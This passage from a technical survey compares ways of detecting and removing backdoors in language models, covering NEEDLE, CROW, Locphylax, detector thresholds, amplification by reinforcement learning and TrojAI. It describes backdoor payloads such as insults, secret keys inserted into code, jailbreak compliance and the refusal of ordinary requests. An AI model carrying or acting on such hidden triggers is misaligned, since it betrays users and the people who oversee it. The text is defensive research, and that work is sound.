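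This protection requires a change to the weights that is $1/\lVert u \rVert$ times as large as in the obvious edit. The change is only 9% larger when the overlap is 0.40, but about twice as large when the overlap is 0.86, and no such edit would exist if b lay entirely inside the refusal subspace. For backdoors that cause refusals, Kim and colleagues therefore estimate b differently. They feed the model the same ordinary answer after the clean and triggered prompts, so that the comparison doesn't simply measure the difference between refusing and answering.

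An edit to one layer also changes the activations that reach the next layer, so refusals could still change. NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, it fits a small linear correction that brings the activations along the refusal directions back towards their old values, without restoring anything along b.

On the Gemma insult backdoor, harmful answers rose by 14.0 percentage points (about 105 of 749 answers) when the researchers removed the backdoor direction alone, by 11.6 points (about 87) when they protected only the main refusal direction, and by 5.8 points (about 44) with the full method. Without the linear correction, the increase was 6.7 points, or six or seven more harmful answers than with the full method. This difference is too small to show that the correction helps.

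With NEEDLE, an owner can also accept a larger loss of ability in return for a smaller loss of safety. When Kim and colleagues edited every layer, ASR fell to zero and harmful answers rose by only 2.1 points, but the average performance loss on the benchmarks grew from 0.2% to 4.1%, and KL divergence grew from 0.05 to 0.22. An owner who cares mostly about safety might prefer this version.

### NEEDLE against the other defences

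The table gives Kim and colleagues' averages over six backdoors for Gemma and Qwen, in that order. A negative loss is an improvement. BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model to find which weights the backdoors alter, suppresses those weights and then fine-tunes.

| Defence | ASR afterwards | Benchmark loss | Change in harmful answers, points | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 2% / 5% | 0.5% / 0.7% | +4.0 / −3.7 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
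| Clean fine-tuning | 69% / 65% | −0.8% / −2.0% | +1.4 / −2.4 | 0.54 / 0.57 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 29% / 30% | −0.7% / −1.9% | +6.0 / +3.4 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| CROW | 5% / 63% | 14.8% / 4.5% | +19.8 / +3.6 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 38% / 28% | −1.6% / −3.9% | +6.5 / +1.4 | 0.73 / 0.69 |

NEEDLE best combines removing the backdoor with limiting side effects, but it has the advantage of using the trigger, which clean fine-tuning, CROW and BD-VAX work without. Overwrite fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it uses the trigger too. It scored slightly better than NEEDLE on the benchmarks, but it left far more of the backdoor in place and changed ordinary outputs much more. NEEDLE had the exact trigger in these experiments, so the results don't cover a defender who has only a fragment from a scanner.

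KL divergence measures how much a mitigation changes a model's outputs, not whether the change is harmful. Clean fine-tuning changed the models' ordinary outputs a lot, yet their benchmark scores rose.

The safety averages combine very different results for individual models. NEEDLE's apparent improvement on Qwen comes mostly from one insult backdoor, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 57% to 28%. Across the other five backdoors, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning changed Gemma's average safety very little because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. In the four Gemma models whose payload was not a refusal, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 23% to 64% before fine-tuning and from 35% to 42% afterwards. Whether fine-tuning made one of these models more or less safe therefore depended on its starting rate.

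### Pushing activations without the trigger

Using NEEDLE requires knowing the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues instead tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it writes. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on the public site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed the refusal direction. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and all of them have different weights from the originals, so a difference in weights doesn't show that a model has a backdoor.

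The researchers worked with 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a steering direction from the six questions Anthropic had used for its probes, which detected triggered prompts very well. Steering with this direction was no better at switching backdoors off than steering with random directions. As in the language-switching experiments, a signal that detects the trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour.

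The random directions are an important control because a strong enough push in any direction will disrupt a learned rule, along with much else. Without them, a tester might see the payload disappear and credit the probe. Harabor and colleagues found no single push that switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger did better, but the intended user wouldn't have the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss steering's damage to written answers, much as such benchmarks missed the damage from CROW.

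The strength of the push also matters, because a stronger push can have different effects as well as do more damage. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these properties, so ordinary steering vectors may well be more predictable. Still, a tester should measure side effects at the strength the service will use, and should test two edits together if the service will use both.

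Switching off attention heads raises a similar problem. In the replication of Yu and colleagues' work, the researcher also sorted the answers to 256 clean prompts. On Qwen, the clean answers began to deteriorate with two heads off, when ASR was still 99%, the same as with every head working. ASR fell to 84% only with four heads off. On Llama-2, switching off 32 heads barely weakened the backdoor and also made the clean answers worse. Neither model had a setting that weakened the backdoor without harming clean answers. The researcher cautions that larger or more capable models might behave differently.

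### Damage that the attack had already done

All these comparisons start from the backdoored model, but planting a backdoor can itself make a model less able. Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, studied backdoors that insert a false step into a model's reasoning, such as multiplying the correct answer by 2.1. Their defence fine-tunes the model to point out suspicious phrases and ignore them. On clean GSM8K problems, accuracy changed as follows:

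| Model | Original | Backdoored | Backdoored, then defended | Lost to the attack | Lost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.9% | 74.4% | 72.8% | 19.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 7.9 points | −2.6 points |

The defended GPT-OSS model scored 21.1 points lower than the original but only 1.6 points lower than the backdoored model, so the attack caused nearly all of the loss. The comparison with the backdoored model is the right one for judging a mitigation, because testers who used only the original would blame the defence for the attack's damage. The comparison with the original matters more for deciding whether to deploy the model, because testers who used only the backdoored model might not notice that the defended one had become much worse at maths.

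Truong and Le also applied their defence to the original models, which had no earlier damage that could obscure its effect. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points for GPT-OSS and 0.7 for Qwen3. The defended models wrongly reported a backdoor in about 1% of clean prompts. An intermediate version, without the last stage of training, did so in 13.4% of them and reduced GPT-OSS's accuracy to 76.5%.

They argue that the remaining false alarms are harmless because the model only ignores phrases such as "In your opinion" that don't affect the answer. That is true of arithmetic, but a user who asks for the model's opinion of an essay may want something different from a summary, and GSM8K doesn't test whether the defended model still distinguishes the two requests.

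The attack also affects the safety baseline. Before any repair, Kim and colleagues' six backdoored versions of the same Gemma model gave harmful answers to between 4% and 64% of harmful requests. The training data probably explains much of this range. The data for the insult backdoors contained only ordinary requests with helpful or insulting answers, while the data for the refusal backdoors included 500 harmful requests with safe refusals, and triggered copies of them.

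NEEDLE raised harmful answers from 6.8% to 15.9% on one of the models with a refusal backdoor. Kim and colleagues note that such backdoors can themselves suppress harmful answers, so part of the increase may come from removing the backdoor rather than from a loss of safety. Only a comparison with a clean model could show how much. KL divergence from the backdoored model can also overstate the damage, because a repair that fully restored the original model would still have a positive divergence if the attack had changed the model's ordinary answers.

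When testers plant the backdoor themselves, they have the original model and can measure all three stages. They can also fine-tune another copy on the same data without the poisoned examples, to check how much damage fine-tuning does on its own. In the replication, the fine-tuning data was poor, and the backdoored Qwen gave worse answers than the original even without the trigger. When a suspect model comes from a stranger, the original may not be available. The tester then can't rule out that some of the measured "loss" is recovery from the attack, or that some of the apparent recovery is loss.

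An attacker might also design a backdoor so that removing it damages the model. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that builds a model to speak well or badly of a politician or another company. This attacker controls the whole training process, so it can use far more poisoned data than an outsider could. It can also add the biased text to the end of an ordinary, useful answer, in the hope that a defence which removes the bias will damage the useful part as well. One of the attacker's explicit goals in the study is for successful removal to destroy a large part of the model's ability.

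Das and colleagues tested CROW and CleanGen, using MMLU to measure ability. Both defences could weaken the backdoors, but only with a substantial drop in MMLU or a large amount of extra computation. CleanGen always needs some extra computation because it runs a second model while the first generates text. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, however, CROW lowered MMLU by at most 4.2 points, even when it ruined the model's written answers. A stable MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that a model is undamaged, although a large drop is good evidence of damage.

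### How small a loss a benchmark can detect

Suppose a tester runs all 1,319 GSM8K problems before and after a repair. The repaired model gets 40 problems wrong that it used to get right, and 25 right that it used to get wrong. If L is the number of answers lost, G the number gained and n the number of questions, the drop in accuracy is

$$d = \frac{L-G}{n} = \frac{40-25}{1319} = 1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

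and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{L + G - \frac{(L-G)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{64.8}}{1319} = 0.61 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval, d ± 1.96 SE, runs from about −0.1 to 2.3 points. Because the interval includes zero, a tester who checked only whether the drop was statistically significant would report no loss. But the interval also includes 2, so if the owner had decided beforehand that a 2-point loss was unacceptable, this test would not have ruled one out. Ruling it out would take about 2,500 questions, assuming answers changed at the same rates.

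The calculation relies on both models having answered the same questions. The 1,254 questions on which the result didn't change add nothing to L or G, so the difficulty of the benchmark largely cancels out. If the tester had kept only the two totals, say 75.1% and 73.9%, and treated them as separate samples, the interval would have run from −2.2 to 4.5 points, nearly three times as wide. It is therefore worth saving every answer as well as the score.

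An average over many benchmarks can hide a clear loss on one. NEEDLE's average loss was below 1% on both of Kim and colleagues' main models, yet GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.5 points on one Gemma model and one Qwen model, both with refusal backdoors. After the edit, each model solved 46 fewer problems. By the formula above, a drop of that size would be within the usual margin of error only if the edit had changed more than 500 answers, which is implausible for so small an edit.

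Scores on small benchmarks can change by several points by chance. HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, so each is worth 0.6 points. NEEDLE lowered one Qwen model's score by 2.4 points (four tasks) and raised another's by 6.7 points (eleven tasks). Neither change is good evidence that the edit affected the model's ability to program.

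## Whether a result carries over to another model, backdoor or training stage

Testers will rarely find a paper that covers their own model and backdoor, so they usually have to decide whether a result from, say, a Llama model with a short trigger phrase applies to a Qwen model with an unknown trigger. Several research groups have studied this by keeping a method fixed and changing the model, trigger, payload or training. Some methods carried over well, but others failed completely after a seemingly small change.

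### Results that carried over

Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax, which plants its own backdoors and then removes them through training, on nine models. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to classify film reviews and gave each copy a backdoor triggered by a word, a phrase or a paragraph. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after three defences. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model before fine-tuning.

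| Trigger | Model | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Mistral | 90.2% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Word | Llama | 88.4% | 78.6% | 17.2% | 7.5% |
| Word | Qwen | 98.0% | 86.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Phrase | Mistral | 96.6% | 22.8% | 49.2% | 9.2% |
| Phrase | Llama | 100% | 100% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Phrase | Qwen | 100% | 84.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Paragraph | Mistral | 100% | 100% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
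| Paragraph | Llama | 94.5% | 92.3% | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| Paragraph | Qwen | 100% | 98.0% | 18.8% | 5.0% |

After Locphylax was applied, the ASR was at most 9.2% and averaged 4.41%. Lin and colleagues report that clean accuracy and general ability stayed within 0.5% of the original model's, although average clean accuracy on Mistral rose by 1.1 points. These results are good evidence that the method works across model families and trigger lengths, but weaker evidence about other payloads, because all nine models did the same simple task and the defender had clean training examples. Lin and colleagues also tested backdoors from reinforcement learning and from direct edits to the weights, but the 4.41% average covers only these nine fine-tuned models.

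Iwahana and colleagues varied the kind of trigger more. In their main experiments, the dummy backdoor's trigger was "BadMagic", while the unknown trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or a sentence structure. Planting and removing the dummy substantially reduced the unknown backdoor's attack success rate across Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the models' ordinary answers stayed about as helpful. If testers know that the payload is compliance with harmful requests, they therefore have some reason to expect the method to work on a new trigger. However, removing an insult backdoor failed to weaken a jailbreak backdoor, which is a reason not to expect the method to work on a new payload.

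Mahmoud and colleagues changed the payload as well. They chose five features of Qwen3-8B using three backdoors, then suppressed each feature in models with four other backdoors. One of these four backdoors made the model refuse ordinary requests, and another made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. The other two, one planted by fine-tuning and one by editing the weights, made it misjudge the sentiment of a text.

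| Reduction in ASR | F33881 | F25828 | F40485 | F59906 | F3459 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 44% | 100% | 68% | 30% | 0% |
| Unsafe advice | 79% | 81% | 8% | 65% | 14% |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentiment, edited weights | 42% | 5% | 7% | 3% | 22% |

Three of the four backdoors depended heavily on at least one feature that Mahmoud and colleagues had found without using those backdoors, which suggests that backdoors have something in common. But suppressing feature F25828 eliminated the refusal backdoor and had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor, so a defender who doesn't know the payload wouldn't know which feature to suppress. Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the shared features together while training a model on poisoned data, which substantially reduced the attack success rate, but someone who has only the finished model can't do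 this.

The general finding holds for six models from three families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The features don't carry over, because a sparse autoencoder describes the activations of one model. A tester with a new model has to find or train an autoencoder for it and search for the features again.

Anthropic's 2024 probes, which scored above 99% AUROC on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, suggested early on that something might carry over between backdoors. In their comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a similar probe on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Pushing activations along the probe's direction produced the unsafe advice on 99% of clean prompts and the wrong sentiment on all of them. Pushing activations in the opposite direction reduced the attack success rate of the unsafe-advice backdoor by 38%, and those of the two sentiment backdoors by less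 than 4%. As in *Ghost Hunt*, a detector may carry over to a new backdoor when a repair based on the same direction does not.

### One model, several backdoors

Kim and colleagues give the clearest evidence that a removal method that works on one backdoor may not work on another. Their results varied widely between the six backdoors in each model, which the averages given earlier for Gemma and Qwen do not show. The table shows the ASR that remained when the trigger was "BadMagic" and the payload was an insult, a refusal or a secret key inserted into code.

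| Defence | Gemma: insult | Gemma: refusal | Gemma: code | Qwen: insult | Qwen: refusal | Qwen: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 22.5% | 100% | 98% | 3.5% | 92% | 98.5% |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 0% | 0.5% | 84% | 1% | 0.5% | 85.5% |
| CROW | 1.5% | 24.5% | 2.5% | 10.5% | 92.5% | 95.5% |
| BD-VAX | 15% | 96.5% | 29.5% | 2% | 54.5% | 74% |
| NEEDLE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 11.5% | 0% |

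Overwrite fine-tuning looks close to perfect in the insult and refusal columns. Someone who tested it on only those two payloads, even on both models, would have greatly overestimated how well it works on the third.

The training data probably explains the failure. Kim and colleagues inserted the trigger into 100 general instructions and trained the model on normal answers to them. But the code backdoor acts only when a prompt both contains the trigger and asks for code. The backdoored model would already have answered most of these instructions normally, so the training had little to correct.

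The KL divergences support this explanation. On triggered prompts, overwrite fine-tuning moved Gemma's next-token probabilities by 5.47 nats for the insult backdoor but only 0.05 nats for the code backdoor, so it had hardly changed how the model responded to coding requests. Fine-tuning on triggered coding requests might have worked much better, but Kim and colleagues didn't try it. A tester who sees a method fail in this way should check its training examples before rejecting it.

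Because Kim and colleagues tested every combination of two models, two triggers and three payloads, their results can also show which kind of change matters most. I.e., take all pairs of backdoored models that differ in only one respect, apply the same defence to both, and average the absolute difference in the remaining ASR:

| Average difference in ASR, points | Only the trigger differs | Only the base model differs | Only the payload differs |
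|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 62 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 2 | 1 | 58 |
| CROW | 8 | 58 | 34 |
| BD-VAX | 25 | 32 | 43 |
| NEEDLE | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Changing the payload made the most difference for every defence except CROW. This fits Iwahana and colleagues' view that backdoors with the same type of payload share mechanisms. But the trigger can also have large effects that the averages don't show. BD-VAX left an ASR of 54.5% on Qwen's refusal backdoor when the trigger was "BadMagic" and 3% when it was "Current year: 2024".

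The comparison covers only two base models of almost the same size and two triggers, both fixed strings, so the first column provides no evidence about triggers based on style or topic. Kim and colleagues also used different training sets for the three payloads, so some of the effect in the last column may come from how firmly they planted each backdoor.

A tester can turn this variation into a rough prediction for the next backdoor. If a method has been tried on k backdoors, with average ASR $\bar a$ and sample standard deviation s, a 95% prediction interval for one more is

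$$\bar a \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

where t is 2.57 for k = 6. BD-VAX's six results on Gemma have an average of 38% and a standard deviation of 38 points. The interval is 38 ± 105 points, which includes every possible ASR. The average is therefore useless as a prediction, although each of the six rates is accurate to about seven points or better. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between backdoors.

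For NEEDLE on Gemma, the average is 1.7% and the standard deviation 2.6 points, so the interval reaches only 9%. That is a much more useful prediction, but it was too low for Qwen, where two of the six backdoors kept ASRs of 11.5% and 15.5%. The interval is still a better guide than the average alone, although the formula assumes a normal distribution, which fits rates near zero poorly, and the six backdoors aren't a random sample.

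### Thresholds that belong to one training recipe

When a detector is applied to a new model, its score may still separate backdoored models from clean ones, but its threshold may be too high or too low.

Khilar set the threshold of a weight-reading detector at the highest score among clean models not used to calibrate it. Those models were all trained at the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Khilar trained new clean models at a quarter of that rate, the detector wrongly flagged two of six, with scores of 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

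When the suspect model is trained at a low learning rate, its weight changes are small, so more of the difference the detector measures comes from the clean model used for comparison. The calibration pairs had no such mismatch. Khilar corrected for this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size among clean models before comparing them. The detector then flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in the test.

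The correction is sensible and takes little work, but six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. By the calculation used earlier for Microsoft's scanner, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would flag none of the six about one time in twenty.

Khilar's detector also had smaller margins on other model families. On SmolLM2, which Khilar used to develop the method, backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. The range was 1.96 to 6.95 on GPT-2 and 1.34 to 4.52 on Qwen. No clean model crossed the threshold in either new family, but the Qwen threshold came from a single clean model. A second clean Qwen model scoring 40% higher would have raised the threshold enough for the detector to miss the weakest backdoor. All of these models have half a billion parameters or fewer.

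The threshold problem becomes worse when the new model is much larger or the adapter has a different shape. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters trained to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The backdoor made an adapter label an attack harmless. One detector used only the weights to measure how unevenly training had changed different parts of the adapter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, its AUROC was 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. At that size, changing the random seed affected the weights more than the backdoor did.

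Even on the small model, the threshold worked for only one adapter size. An adapter passes the model's activations through a bottleneck, and its rank is the width of that bottleneck. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The underlying score still separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly at both ranks, so new thresholds would fix the problem. An adapter's settings file states its rank, so a user can easily notice the mismatch. A change in learning rate is harder to notice, because the person who uploaded the model may not have disclosed it.

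On Llama-3.2-1B, the measure of unevenness did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56, but the average size of the changes perfectly separated the adapters with backdoors from those without. However, Lelle compared only six adapters and already knew which had backdoors. A tester with one suspect adapter and no labelled examples couldn't have known that the unevenness measure no longer worked or which statistic to use instead.

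Lelle's other detector runs the adapter on known attacks with different phrases placed in front of them, and records how often each phrase makes the adapter call the attacks harmless. The threshold from the 1.5-billion-parameter model carried over to the 7-billion-parameter model and to Llama without adjustment. This is probably because the score is a rate of wrong answers, which measures the payload directly instead of a side effect in the weights and means the same thing on any model.

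The detector's weak point is the choice of phrases. It made no errors on the original adapters when some of the phrases resembled the trigger, but when none did, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters, with no false alarms. Models also respond to different parts of the same trigger, in this case "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites an internet standard. On Qwen, almost any phrase that mentioned an RFC worked, with an average ASR of 96%, while citations of other standards averaged 17%. On Llama, the important word was "per", and phrases that began with it averaged 90% even when they had nothing to do with standards. A list of trigger variants found on one model may therefore miss the ones that work on another.

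### Layers, directions and assumptions

Removal methods often depend on where a model represents the backdoor, which varies even between models of similar size. When Kim and colleagues estimated the backdoor direction from only the last token of the prompt and removed it, ASR stayed at 100% on Gemma but fell to 9% on Qwen. Researchers who had tested only Qwen might have adopted this shortcut because it was simpler and did less damage to the model's safety.

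Khilar also found differences between models. Reading only the attention weights recovered the trigger in all three GPT-2 models but in none of the three Qwen or three Pythia models. Reading the feed-forward weights, which process each position separately, recovered it in all nine. To disable the backdoor, Khilar had to restore 7 early layers to their original state in one model, 9 in another and 15 in a third. A published layer number is best treated as a starting point for a search on the new model.

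This may be why NEEDLE, which estimates its direction afresh each time, carried over better than most methods in Kim and colleagues' tests. It also reduced ASR to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and to 5% and 2% on smaller models backdoored by training all the weights instead of a small adapter. However, each of these additional results comes from a single insult backdoor, and insults were not the hardest payload for NEEDLE.

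Some methods need the suspect model to have a particular ability. BEEAR trains a model to stay safe when its activations are disturbed, using refusals that the model itself writes as examples of safe behaviour. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested BEEAR on small models with a jailbreak backdoor. ASR fell from 52% to 0% on the base version of Qwen3-4B, but only from 88% to 55% on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, and it barely changed on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Li and colleagues suggest that a model which doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests gives BEEAR poor examples to learn from. That explanation is plausible for the base Llama models, but BEEAR also failed on the instruction-tuned Llama model, where one measure of ASR rose by 20 points.

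BEEAR also assumes that strengthening refusals will counter the payload, so it would not be expected to help when the unwanted behaviour is refusing too much. It did almost nothing against over-refusal in the Llama models, but on Qwen3-4B it reduced over-refusal by 39 points on one set of prompts and 53 on another. A tester can use a method's assumptions to predict where it may fail, but the prediction still needs to be tested.

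BEAT, a screen that earlier tests found almost useless against refusal backdoors, has a similar limitation. It places a harmful question next to the user's prompt and checks whether the prompt makes the model less likely to refuse the question. A jailbreak trigger has that effect, but BEAT misses triggers that cause refusals because they don't.

The way an attacker plants the backdoor can matter too. Li and colleagues note that BEEAR offers virtually no protection against EmbedX, a backdoor based in the embedding layer, where a model turns tokens into numbers. They also tested Vaccine, which prepares a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, against backdoors made by editing the weights directly. On one combination of model and task, Vaccine reduced ASR from 40% to 9.5%, but clean accuracy also fell from 32% to 13%, so the reduction was of little practical use. On some other combinations, Vaccine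 made the backdoor considerably stronger.

### The same model after more training

A test result for the right model and backdoor may no longer hold if someone has trained the model further since the test. Developers fine-tune downloaded models for their own tasks, add safety training and merge in adapters. Each step can weaken a backdoor, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples removes some backdoors but not others. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, 100 clean examples reduced the ASR of the four insult backdoors to between 0% and 22.5%, but left that of the eight refusal and code backdoors at 92% or more. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the result depended more on the model. The one-word trigger almost stopped working on Mistral but still worked on most prompts on Llama and Qwen. After Khilar gave 17 small models one pass of clean fine-tuning, their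 average ASR was still 99%.

Kim and colleagues found insult backdoors easier to remove than refusal backdoors, but the difference may come from the training rather than the payload. They had trained the refusal and code backdoors on two to three times as many examples as the insult backdoors, including more clean examples that taught the model when *not* to produce the payload. In either case, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data shouldn't count on the fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

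Safety training gives equally mixed results. Li and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in five models, then trained each of them to refuse 50 harmful requests:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 64% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 82% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 84% | 86% |

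The test used 50 prompts, so the increases amount to between one and four answers and could easily be due to chance. The fall on the instruction-tuned Qwen model is far too large to be explained that way. The two Qwen models have the same architecture and differ mainly in whether they had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, yet the same safety training nearly eliminated the backdoor in the instruction-tuned model and did nothing useful in the other.

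The training also did unexpected damage to the base Llama-3.2-3B. Before training, the model complied with 10% of harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger, and afterwards it complied with all of them. The trigger no longer made any difference because the model had stopped refusing anything, so a tester who only compared triggered and clean prompts would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

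The backdoor in these experiments came from earlier work on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had found that such backdoors resist this kind of safety training. The new results for Qwen show that discouraging results, like encouraging ones, may not carry over to another model. A method that requires few resources is worth trying again on a new model even if it failed on an old one, provided that someone measures the outcome.

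Backdoors planted during pretraining can also survive later training on clean data. Li and colleagues took two published versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, that had been backdoored during pretraining. They fine-tuned both to classify film reviews and news articles, using two kinds of adapter. Without a defence, ASR after fine-tuning was at least 99.7% in all eight combinations of model, task and adapter. This is a lenient test of survival, because adapters leave most of the original weights unchanged and RoBERTa is tiny by current standards. Souly and colleagues provide better evidence for larger language models. They found that backdoors fade slowly under continued clean pretraining, which also suggests that a few more rounds of clean training may not be enough to remove them.

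A defence called Obliviate, applied during the same fine-tuning, reduced ASR to 4% in one setup and left it at 100% in another with the same backdoored RoBERTa model. The two setups differed only in the task and the kind of adapter.

Later training can also strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted an unwanted behaviour in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so weakly that it appeared in at most 0.2% of answers. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using clean data and an unmodified reward. Afterwards, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 98% of answers to prompts like those used in training, and in 13% to 30% of answers to other questions. Reinforcement learning strengthened the planted behaviour because it earned a high reward in these experiments.

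Some versions of the behaviour had a trigger and others did not. When there was a trigger, tests that left it out could miss the increase. On Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from about 1% to about 30% on new prompts with the trigger but stayed at zero on prompts without it. Testing too early could also miss the behaviour. In one Qwen3-8B run without a trigger, a check after 100 steps would have found nothing, because the rate on training prompts was exactly 0% for the first 144 steps. By step 300 it was close to 100%.

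The effect isn't inevitable. When Lai and colleagues planted the behaviour more weakly still, the same reinforcement learning failed to amplify it. But the tests that people normally run are too small to tell a harmless remnant from one that could grow. If the true rate is 0.2%, a tester who tries 200 prompts has a 67% chance of seeing no payload at all:

$$(1-0.002)^{200} \approx 0.67$$

Watching the model's answers during training may not solve this. Lai and colleagues had a language model audit a sample of transcripts, and only one of its 22 alarms was correct. They think a reviewer who knew what to look for would probably have done better.

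It is unclear whether a repaired backdoor would return in the same way. Lai and colleagues planted a weak behaviour and never tried to remove it, and a good repair may leave less of the backdoor behind than weak planting does. Kim and colleagues leave to future work whether NEEDLE's repairs survive further fine-tuning. Until someone tests this, a low ASR after a repair is evidence only about the repaired model as it stands, and anyone who trains it further should measure the ASR again afterwards.

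Measurements of collateral loss can also go out of date when a model is trained further. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 5,000 ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful requests it refused rose from 82% to 95%. In a different run, designed to weaken the model's safety using only harmless examples, the share fell from 74% to 6%. Testing the original model's safety or checking the training data for harmful content could not have predicted either result.

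Merging can change a model without further training. When Li and colleagues merged a backdoored adapter with one trained for an ordinary task, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on 99 jailbreak test prompts fell from 98–99% to 9–10%, while accuracy on the ordinary task changed by about one percentage point. Testing the base model and the task adapter would not have revealed the problem, so a company needs to run its backdoor tests on the merged model it will deploy.

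## Whether planted test backdoors stand in for real ones

A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has to try a mitigation on planted backdoors and assume it would work about as well on the real one.

### What the inference requires

Suppose a tester plants 19 backdoors and a mitigation removes all of them. If the real backdoor is the same sort of thing as the 19, then before the test each of the 20 was equally likely to be one that the mitigation misses. The chance of 19 successes followed by a failure on the real backdoor was therefore at most one in 20. For k planted backdoors,

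$$P(k \text{ successes, then a failure on the real backdoor}) \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Nearly everything depends on the "if". Let q be the probability that the real backdoor is of the kind tested, f the mitigation's failure rate on that kind, and g its failure rate on other kinds. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) = qf + (1-q)g$$

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the real backdoor resembles the planted ones, and that a mitigation fails on 5% of backdoors that resemble them and 60% of those that don't. The mitigation then has a 21.5% chance of failing on the real backdoor. Halving the 5% failure rate reduces this only to about 20%, because most of the risk comes from backdoors unlike those tested. A tester therefore gains little by planting more of the same kind.

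A planted backdoor is a fair stand-in for a real one only if the planting worked and the mitigation responds to the backdoor itself, not to a side effect of planting it, such as general damage to the model. The test must also cover the kind of trigger, payload and training that the attacker used, and the attacker must not have designed the real backdoor to pass the test.

The tester also has to choose a model in which to plant the backdoors. A copy of the suspect model is the closest match, but it may already have a backdoor, and Lin and colleagues found that planting a new backdoor can overwrite an old one. Measuring a scanner's false positive rate requires clean models, and nobody knows whether an untouched copy of the suspect model is clean. If the scanner flags that copy, the tester can't tell whether the alarm is false or the scanner has found a real backdoor. The clean models therefore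 have to come from elsewhere, preferably from the same family and with well-documented histories.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, tested mitigations on planted backdoors. According to Reese and colleagues, its test teams trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors, which the programme calls Trojans, in about half of them. The models ranged from malware detectors with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Only 194 of the 19,264, or 1%, came from the rounds on large language models, so most of the programme's lessons come from image classifiers and other small models.

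Each detection round had a public set of training models and a test set that the competing research teams never saw. The teams sent their detectors as packaged programs to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran them on its own machines without network access. This kept researchers from examining the test models' outputs and working out some of the answers by hand. Teams could still tune a detector gradually to the test set, because they could submit a new version about every 12 hours. Most rounds had a second hidden set, called the holdout, to reveal whether teams had done this.

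NIST released fewer training models as the programme went on, to encourage methods that work with little prior information. In the October 2024 detection round for language models, it released 11 models and kept 136 hidden. In the corresponding mitigation round, it released two and kept 21 hidden.

The choice of metric influenced what the teams built. NIST first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's estimated probability of a backdoor, the loss for that model is

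$$-\big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

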